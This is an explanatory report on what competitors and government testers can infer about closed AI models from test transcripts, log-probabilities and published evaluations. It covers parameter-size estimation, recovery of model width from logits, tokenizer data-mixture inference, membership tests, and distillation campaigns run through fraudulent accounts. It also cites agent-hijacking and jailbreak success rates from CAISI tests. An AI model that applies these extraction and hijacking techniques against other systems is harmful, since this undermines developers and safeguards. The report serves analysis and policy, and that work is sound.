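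When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48. The range that should contain the true size nine times out of ten runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters (range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion (range 1.1 to 11.2 trillion). The real uncertainty is probably larger, because only two of the open models used for comparison have more than about a trillion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, recall scores follow the total number of parameters more closely than the active number, so they provide information about total size that speed mostly does not.

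The estimates are also very sensitive to a model's caution. A model that answers "I don't know" to a tenth of the test's questions when it could have answered them loses ten points and looks about four times smaller than it is. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later versions declining to answer more often, not to their being smaller.

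The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. For *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, two researchers reran the original paper's code and found that a scoring rule contradicted the paper's description and that about 9% of the questions had ambiguous or wrong answers. When they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to 1.5 trillion, which they didn't consider reliable either. Li accepted the criticism, explained that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days, and said the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version removes 89 doubtful questions and gives ranges, but its central estimate for GPT-5.5 is still three times the critics' figure.

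Testers can also estimate a model's size from how well it has memorised famous texts, because almost every large model has them in its training data and larger models memorise them better. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models short fragments of 37 such texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, and checked whether they supplied the right next word. This takes about 123,000 short prompts per model. For each of 19 dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, Nikolić calibrated the method without that model and estimated its size to within a factor of two. For 16 mixture-of-experts models, the method gave only a minimum size, which ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The method fails if a developer has trained the model to forget the texts, for instance because of copyright.

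The table compares estimates for five closed models. Their developers have not published the true sizes.

| Model | From speed, price or server memory | From famous texts (Nikolić) | From rare facts (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 200 billion | At least 111 billion | 720 billion (first version) |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 1 to 2 trillion | No estimate | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 trillion | No estimate | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
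| GPT-5.4 | No estimate | At least 111 billion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No estimate | At least 433 billion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |

Most of these figures are compatible, but mainly because their ranges are so wide. A competitor could use them to tell a very large model from a small one, but not to determine whether GPT-5.4 is larger than Claude Opus 4.6.

### What a government tester could add

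A government tester with full log-probabilities could avoid most of the work that the 2024 attacks required. Each answer would supply a complete column of scores, and Finlayson and colleagues found that about 1,000 more columns than the model's width were enough to determine it. For a model 4,096 wide, that means roughly 5,100 answers. Carlini and colleagues estimated that finding gpt-3.5-turbo's width through the customer interface took up to 40 million queries.

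If Larkfield supplied full log-probabilities during the break-in tests, the 2,000 saved transcripts would almost certainly contain enough data to find Heron's width, because every token in a transcript has its own column of scores. The testers wouldn't need to attack the model. Anyone who later obtained the archive could calculate the width on an ordinary computer, even if the testers had never thought of doing so.

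The risk depends on which scores, if any, the developer supplies. To mark a multiple-choice question, a tester may need log-probabilities only for the four answer letters. A table of those scores has four rows, so it has at most four non-zero singular values and can't reveal a model width in the thousands.

Full log-probabilities could also show what a developer had changed between two versions of a model. Finlayson and colleagues explain that if the scores change but stay within the same d dimensions, the developer has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the dimensions themselves change, the developer has probably retrained the whole model. Testers who noticed that Heron had become faster under the same version label could use this comparison to narrow down the reason.

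*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that the hidden state can also be recovered from log-probabilities, though scrambled by an unknown d × d matrix. A tester with full log-probabilities would therefore have one set of the model's activations in scrambled form, even without white-box access.

Before a launch, testers and a few trusted partners may be the only outsiders who can use these methods. They may also get better data than later customers. Response times are less noisy when few other people are using the servers. A version with reduced safeguards might also decline fewer of the questions about rare facts, although the tendency to answer "I don't know" may come from a different part of the training and remain.

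Officials would learn the most if the high-security environments in the unpublished federal framework were government machines. They would know exactly which chips the model ran on, which would remove one of the main sources of error in estimates based on the model's speed. They could also work out the total number of parameters almost exactly from the size of the weights file. For example, a two-terabyte file with one byte per parameter holds about two trillion parameters.

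### Why the width is not the design

A competitor couldn't rebuild a model from its width alone. By a common rule of thumb, a dense transformer has about 12 × (number of layers) × (width)² parameters. At a width of 4,096, a model with 32 layers would have about 6.4 billion parameters, and one with 64 layers would have about 12.9 billion. A mixture-of-experts model of the same width could have many times more. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters because most known models of that width do, but they warned that the total could be much higher.

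A developer could also fake the width that a tester infers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768 by adding extra weights and random noise at the last layer.

The scrambled last layer is a small part of a model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it has about 410 million parameters, or 6% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to work back to earlier layers, because the calculations there are not simple multiplications that linear algebra can undo. They also saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. Finlayson and colleagues agreed that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. OpenAI still asked for gpt-3.5-turbo's width to stay secret, so it evidently saw some value in secrecy.

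A rival would probably care more about running costs, since they limit how far a competitor can cut its prices. It could estimate active parameters from the model's speed and total parameters from its recall, then combine the two. But if the estimate of active parameters is wrong by a factor of two and the estimate of total parameters by a factor of 3.2, the ratio between them could be wrong by a factor of more than six.

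Architecture is also less of a secret because the developers of open-weight models publish complete designs that anyone can copy. They usually still keep their training data and methods private, and someone who wanted to infer those would have to study what the model writes.

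## Working out training methods and copying abilities from test transcripts

Researchers outside government have estimated how much computer code a developer's training data contains, tested whether the data included a particular text, and worked out roughly when the data ends. Their results are far too limited to serve as instructions for building a model. A rival with a set of test transcripts could train its own model on them without working out any of these details. No public account describes anyone doing that with transcripts from a government test.

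### Data proportions from a tokenizer

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most tokenizers learn their tokens by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The training program starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merges that pair into one token. It then recounts and merges again, usually tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer keeps the merges in order, which preserves a ranking of how common the pairs were.

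Suppose a sample contains only English and code, and the tokenizer merged these three pairs in the order shown. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 6 |
| semicolon + new line | 0 | 24 |
| a + n | 20 | 4 |

If code makes up a share c of the sample, the first pair occurs 30(1 − c) + 6c times per 1,000 and the second 24c times. The first came out ahead, so c is at most 62.5%. The second pair also beat the third, so 24c is at least 20(1 − c) + 4c, which means c is at least 50%. Three merges have already narrowed the share of code to between 50% and 62.5%. (The example ignores the fact that each merge changes the later counts.)

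Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, did this with thousands of merges at once, looking for the proportions that violated the inequalities least. On tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of ten languages, their estimate of each language's share was typically off by about 0.015 percentage points. For five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, the typical error was larger, about 1.3 points, because their vocabularies overlap. They then estimated that code made up 63% of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5% for that of the first Claude models, and that text in languages other than English rose from 3% for GPT-3.5 to 39% for GPT-4o.

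The main weakness is that a developer can train the tokenizer and the model on different text. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, but the estimate from the tokenizer was 23.1%. The analyst also needs sample text that resembles the developer's. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia instead of web pages, their typical error for ten languages rose to 1.7 points.

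A newer method estimates how common each individual token was. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, used the fact that tokens merged earlier have lower numbers and tend to be more frequent. Their best average error was 3% of a token's true frequency, but it was about 24% with one poorly matched kind of reference text. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, a Chinese developer of competing models.

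Government testers often gain nothing here, because many developers publish their tokenizers so that customers can predict their bills. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists where to download the tokenizers for Gemini, GPT-3 and DeepSeek. But Anthropic kept Claude 3's tokenizer private. If a developer gave testers full log-probabilities for a model with a private tokenizer, the testers would probably see its whole vocabulary, and if the tokens were numbered, they could also apply the newer method.

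### Tests for a particular text

Researchers use membership tests to try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. They usually score these tests by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

One version needs only the tokenizer. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, looked for rare strings that had become tokens and that a particular website used often. A site in the tokenizer's training data may have supplied the extra occurrences that made those strings common enough to become tokens. The test's AUC rose from 0.75 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens to 0.875 for one of 200,000. With the larger vocabulary, it identified 37% of the sites in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the sites outside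 it. They tried it on only one collection of web pages, and the analyst has to know how the developer trained the tokenizer.

Tests of the model itself rely on its tendency to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, used only the words that commercial models returned. They gave a model the start of a passage, asked for the next word ten times, and measured how close the answers came to the real word. They worked through the passage word by word in this way, then repeated the process once with texts from the training data placed before the passage and once with texts from outside it. A 30-word passage could take 900 queries. The AUC for identifying training text was 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat.

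Those figures are probably too high. Many benchmarks treat text from before a model's cut-off date as training data and later text as unseen, so a test can score well just by recognising recent subjects. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) criticised earlier results for this reason, and Niu and colleagues tested the commercial models on the successor to one of those benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues avoided the problem by training more than 4,000 small models on random selections from the same data. When a model saw each text only once, as is common in large training runs, even one of the strongest known tests stayed below 0.7.

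The text-only test also requires knowing some of the answer in advance. In a trial on an open model, Niu and colleagues mislabelled 6 of the 14 texts they placed in front of each passage, and the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.49.

These tests would be more useful to a copyright owner than to a competitor, who would rather know how the developer chose and filtered its data. An archive of hacking transcripts wouldn't help much with either purpose, because each suspected text needs its own queries. Testers with live access and log-probabilities could score a passage in one pass instead of sampling repeatedly.

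### Knowledge cut-off dates

A model's knowledge of events usually drops sharply near the end of its training data. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) looked for this drop by asking models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They found it in November 2024 for xAI's Grok-4, which matches the cutoff date the company had given. The drop came one month before the developer's date for Claude Sonnet 4, three months before for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and ten months before for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Asking a model for its cutoff date can be much less accurate, and Grok-4 gave one a year too early.

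Claude Sonnet 4 also had a smaller drop in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggested that Anthropic might have trained it first on data up to that month, then on a more limited set of newer text. If so, the method can reveal stages of training as well as a date. But the model refused nearly half the questions about the period between the two drops, and a refusal may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge.

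*HindsightBench* (2026), which measured knowledge cut-offs for twelve models, also found that they tended to be earlier than the ones the developers stated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that some knowledge can also extend up to a few months past the official date.

Many developers publish a model's training data cut-off date at launch, so the date is most valuable before then. Transcripts of hacking tests could reveal it by accident. If Heron used a software flaw that became public in September, and hadn't looked it up, its training data probably extends to at least September.

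### The style of reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can also hint at how the developer trained the model. Developers can encourage habits such as checking work by using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. If Heron always tried a command on a copy of a file before touching the original, an analyst might guess that Larkfield had rewarded caution. But the trace would look much the same if Larkfield had instead trained Heron on examples written by careful engineers.

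Inferring from a transcript how a model was trained is informed guesswork, without the measured error rates of the other methods. To repeat the training process, a rival would need the reward rules, the number of practice tasks and the attempts that failed during training, none of which are in the transcript. But the transcript does contain worked solutions that the rival could train on.

### How distillation works

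Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A company copying someone else's model collects that model's answers to many prompts, discards the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

For each token of a teacher's answer, the training program calculates a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability that the student gave to that token. The loss is about 3.0 when p is 5% and about 0.7 when p is 50%. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss. The student can learn more from each example if the teacher's log-probabilities are also available. For example, they might show that the teacher gave "scan" 60%, "read" 30% and everything else 10%, when the text shows only that it wrote "scan".

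Transcripts of hard tasks with visible reasoning make especially good training material. A hacking task may end in a single password, and a student model would learn almost nothing from that password about how to find the next one. The reasoning and commands that led to it provide many steps to imitate. Testers also grade the attempts, so a rival wouldn't have to work out which ones succeeded. If Heron succeeded in 60% of its 2,000 attempts, the archive would contain 1,200 checked solutions. Ordinary customers might be unable to collect similar transcripts, because their version of the model would refuse some of the tasks and might hide its reasoning.

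### The distillation dispute of 2026

Developers say rivals have already done this through commercial services. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which the company attributed to the Chinese developers MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Google reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

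Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already completed, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. A tester's archive can contain the actual traces, as AISI's does for Mythos 5, so a rival that obtained the archive wouldn't need to reconstruct them.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that such campaigns helped foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made a more detailed accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies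 said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also said that Moonshot had used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

According to the agencies, the companies gained commercial access through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers that disguised their customers, and shared subscriptions. The advisory contains no accusation that they obtained anything from CAISI, AISI or another official tester.

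Part of its timeline is also doubtful. The agencies listed Claude Sonnet 4 among the models DeepSeek had used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, before Claude Sonnet 4's release in May of that year. Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore have contributed only to a later version of R1.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. Its *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use. The ministry accused the United States of double standards, because American companies had reported distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Its earlier reply to accusations about Kimi K3 was similar. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a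 translation from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that China denied distilling American models while describing the practice as widespread in both countries.

The double-standards argument doesn't settle the complaint about access. Chinese developers release many models for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and says its rivals used false accounts to gain access. The ministry responds that such geographic restrictions are themselves unfair.

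Showing who collected the answers is easier than showing what they did with them. Anthropic relied on internet addresses, account data and information from other companies, and traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Someone with only the finished student model would have to look for traces of the teacher, such as its favourite phrases or its name. Such traces are weak evidence because the web is full of chatbot text that a developer could collect by accident. A distiller can also remove the name. The US agencies said that MiniMax had tried to make Anthropic's coding tool identify as a MiniMax product, and answers produced that way might not mention Claude at all.

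### What a test archive could transfer

Many evaluations are tiny compared with the largest alleged campaigns. *LLMLagBench* has 1,713 questions, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), an academic test of whether models can judge their own knowledge, used 8,904 prompts per model. Hacking tests produce more text because a model may issue dozens of commands in one attempt. AISI's archive contains nearly four million messages, an average of about 100 per transcript. If Heron's transcripts were equally long and Heron wrote half the messages, its 2,000 attempts would yield about 100,000 model outputs.

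| Collection | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| *LLMLagBench* | 1,713 questions per model |
| *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* | 8,904 prompts per model |
| Heron's hacking test (hypothetical) | 100,000 model outputs |
| Attack reported by Google | 100,000 queries |
| DeepSeek, as alleged by Anthropic | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| AISI's archive | 2 million model outputs, if models wrote half the messages |
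| Moonshot, as alleged by Anthropic | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax, as alleged by Anthropic | Over 13 million exchanges |

By this count, one large hacking test could match the smaller alleged campaigns. But Heron's outputs cover only 200 tasks, while a distiller would choose prompts to cover as much of the desired ability as possible. AISI's archive is much larger, but it mixes outputs from many models from different years, and some of the older models would now be poor ones to distill from.

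A rival couldn't copy Heron's general ability from its test archive, which would contain almost nothing about law, medicine or most kinds of programming. Even the campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on a few abilities, such as coding and using software tools. The companies it accused also had their own models to build on.

Copying a narrow ability is more plausible. A company whose model already understood computer networks but planned its attacks badly might improve it by training on 1,200 checked solutions. A weaker model would probably memorise the 200 tasks and fail on new ones. The result would depend heavily on what the model could already do, so the number of transcripts alone isn't enough to judge how serious the risk is.

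Copying a model's method for a task takes the least material. An engineer who read a single transcript could learn which tools Heron used, in what order, and how it recovered from a mistake, then write those steps into another model's instructions. The tasks could also be useful for reinforcement learning. Anthropic said some distillers wanted tens of thousands of tasks for that purpose, so 200 would be only a start.

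Like most other knowledge from the test, most of the archive would lose value once Heron was on sale. The exceptions are the hidden reasoning traces and the answers given without safeguards. Rivals may start copying a new model soon after its release. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

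## What published test results tell competitors

When a government publishes its test results, competitors can learn from them without any leak. CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, most of which also gave scores for named American models. AISI has published results for American models, including one model that only a few dozen companies could use at the time. It is unclear whether competitors gained much from these results, because developers also publish their own and most of the Chinese models are free to download.

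### The first DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

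CAISI's (2025) later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking lists scores for the same models. GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but they scored 89.8% and 89% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. An American company deciding where to compete with DeepSeek would choose jobs that resemble the Cybench tasks. DeepSeek's managers could see the same weakness, but they had probably run both benchmarks already, since both are public.

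The cost figure may have been more useful to a sales team, since DeepSeek was known for low prices. One American model, identified as GPT-5 mini in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. A customer can't work that out from a price list, because the bill also depends on how many tokens a model uses to finish a job.

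Buyers also learned how the models compared on security. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on the American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to promote American industry, saying they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

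The Kimi evaluation also contained information useful to investors. K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Anyone could have looked up the download counts, but CAISI published them alongside test results showing only a modest improvement on V3.1.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The scores below are percentages, except for the overall rating.

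| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | No score | 46 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
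| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall rating | All five fields | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the overall rating with a method from school testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

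p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The eight-month figure comes from matching V4 Pro to GPT-5, which performed about as well and came out eight months earlier. It therefore shows when an American company reached V4 Pro's level. A rival or investor who reads it as the time DeepSeek needs to catch up is also assuming that both sides will keep improving at the same pace.

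DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between these results and CAISI's. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests but 34 points behind on PortBench. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick the tests that made DeepSeek look worst. Its hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 puzzles and estimated the full score from those. This was the only hacking benchmark in V4 Pro's evaluation, and hacking counted for a fifth of the overall rating.

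Other estimates of the national gap are smaller. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. The newspaper is state-owned, but a 3% gap on one set of tests could be compatible with a lag of several months, as the mathematics scores show. Chinese companies could also use CAISI's chart to compare themselves with each other. Digital Today noted that V4 Pro was about 200 points above Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which gives V4 Pro roughly three times the odds of solving a given task.

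The price comparison had changed since September. CAISI looked for an American model similar to DeepSeek's V4 Pro in ability and price and found only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. List prices explain part of that range. Per million tokens, DeepSeek charged $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output, while OpenAI charged $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50.

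Suppose both models use the same number of tokens. An agent that rereads its own notes might take in 20,000 new tokens and 980,000 cached ones, and write 20,000. That costs about 12 cents with V4 Pro and 18 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Summarising one long document, with 20,000 new tokens in and 2,000 out, costs 4.2 cents with V4 Pro and 2.4 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI's sales staff could do this arithmetic themselves, but CAISI added the average amount each model actually cost on tasks that both had solved.

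### What competitors could not have measured themselves

Anyone with enough computing power could repeat much of the V4 Pro evaluation by downloading the model and running the public benchmarks. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it had set the model up correctly. American developers publish many similar results in their models' system cards.

PortBench was different because CAISI had built it and kept it private, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on the questions or run the test itself. DeepSeek learned from the published result that its model was weak at rewriting programs, but it didn't get the tasks to practise on.

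CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) revealed more about American companies, although its subject was a Chinese model. It lists scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and for GPT-5.5, all tested with the developers' outside filters switched off and only the models' own trained refusals active. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. On hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%, but given the margins of error, chance could explain the difference. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

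The internal table in the Heron example contained the same kind of information. OpenAI could see from CAISI's table that it was behind Anthropic in writing exploits and about equal in rewriting programs. It could not have bought access to Mythos Preview to find this out, and it had no copy of PortBench. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were on sale to the public, so competitors could learn less from their scores, except on tasks that the filters would normally block.

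Published test results can also prompt guesses about how a developer trained its model. After AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 far behind American models at hacking, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested in its headline that distillation might be the reason. Low scores are weak evidence of distillation, because a model whose developer had spent little on hacking skills could get the same results.

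### Proof of possibility

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers one closed model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Access was limited to about 50 companies, according to The Decoder. AppSec Adventures (2026), a security blog that summarised the evaluation under the same title, gives the main figures. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

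A competitor who reads this learns that a language model can do the task, even with no hint of how Anthropic did it. That knowledge can be worth money. Suppose training a model to attack networks would cost a developer $50 million, and success would be worth $200 million. If its managers think the chance of success is 20%, the expected return is $40 million and they drop the plan. After seeing that another company's model has finished the simulation, they might raise their estimate to 50%. The expected return is then $100 million, and they go ahead.

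This effect is plausible, but no developer is publicly known to have changed its plans because of AISI's results. Anthropic had also already called Mythos unusually good at finding security flaws, and Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, read AISI's analysis as support for that claim. Independent confirmation is still useful to rivals, who might dismiss a company's boast about its own product.

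Willison also cited the writer Drew Breunig, who noticed in AISI's results that Mythos did better the more tokens the testers used. Breunig concluded that defenders would have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. A competitor could conclude from the same result that customers would have a reason to keep buying tokens. An investor might care more about that than the success rate.

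Repeated tests show how quickly a developer's models are improving. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the newer version outperformed both its predecessor and GPT-5.5. The rise on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, but the "Cooling Tower" result makes it more likely that the model really improved.

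AISI also publishes estimates of how fast the whole field is advancing. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026). Over a year, the first rate means a 2.8-fold increase and the second nearly a sixfold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. A developer planning its next model could use these figures to judge how good it will have to be at launch. Defenders need the same figures to decide how fast they must fix their systems, and it's hard to see how AISI could warn them without also informing developers.

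### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the account, which came from unnamed sources. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The reported reasons did not include protecting developers' trade secrets. The White House said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government's own use.

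In May, the Commerce Department had already taken down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The first objection from Congress came from within the president's party. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. He also noted that CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. So for Budd, one purpose of publishing was to inform American competitors.

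CAISI published two more evaluations after the reported order, both of Chinese models. The one on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished or revised it after the cover date. CAISI published the other, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with UK AISI on 23 July. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The text doesn't name the leading American models and gives only their average of 28.5 steps. But if the test conditions were the same, a reader who remembered AISI's April figures could see that K3 had done about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

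These two publications mean that the halt was incomplete in July, either because it didn't cover foreign models or because someone approved exceptions. The publications don't show that normal publication had resumed. The Kimi K3 assessment was still the newest model evaluation on a list of NIST news archived in August, and in November ABC News said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

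Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for answers by 1 September on why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and whether it would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. The administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish such findings "as appropriate". CAISI had done so for Kimi K2 Thinking, which repeated about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Khanna complained that the latest evaluations left such results out. They were already missing from the V4 Pro evaluation in May, before the June order. The White House did not respond to ABC News' specific questions about the centre in November.

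### What secrecy protects and who loses by it

Fear of misuse justifies withholding some parts of an evaluation more than others. A working jailbreak, or a transcript of a successful attack, could help a criminal directly. A score of 57% on ExploitBench doesn't help anyone break into a network or give anyone access to Mythos Preview. A criminal could learn which model to download from CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks, but he could find that out himself in an afternoon.

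If test results are withheld, buyers can't use them to compare models, which is the most obvious benefit of publishing them. For example, a bank that wants to move its old programs to a newer language might be choosing between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggest that the two are about equal, but V4 Pro scored 44% on CAISI's PortBench and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The bank can only get those scores if CAISI publishes them. In other industries, the government provides such information as a public service. ABC News gives the example of car safety, where federal researchers crash new cars into walls and publish the results.

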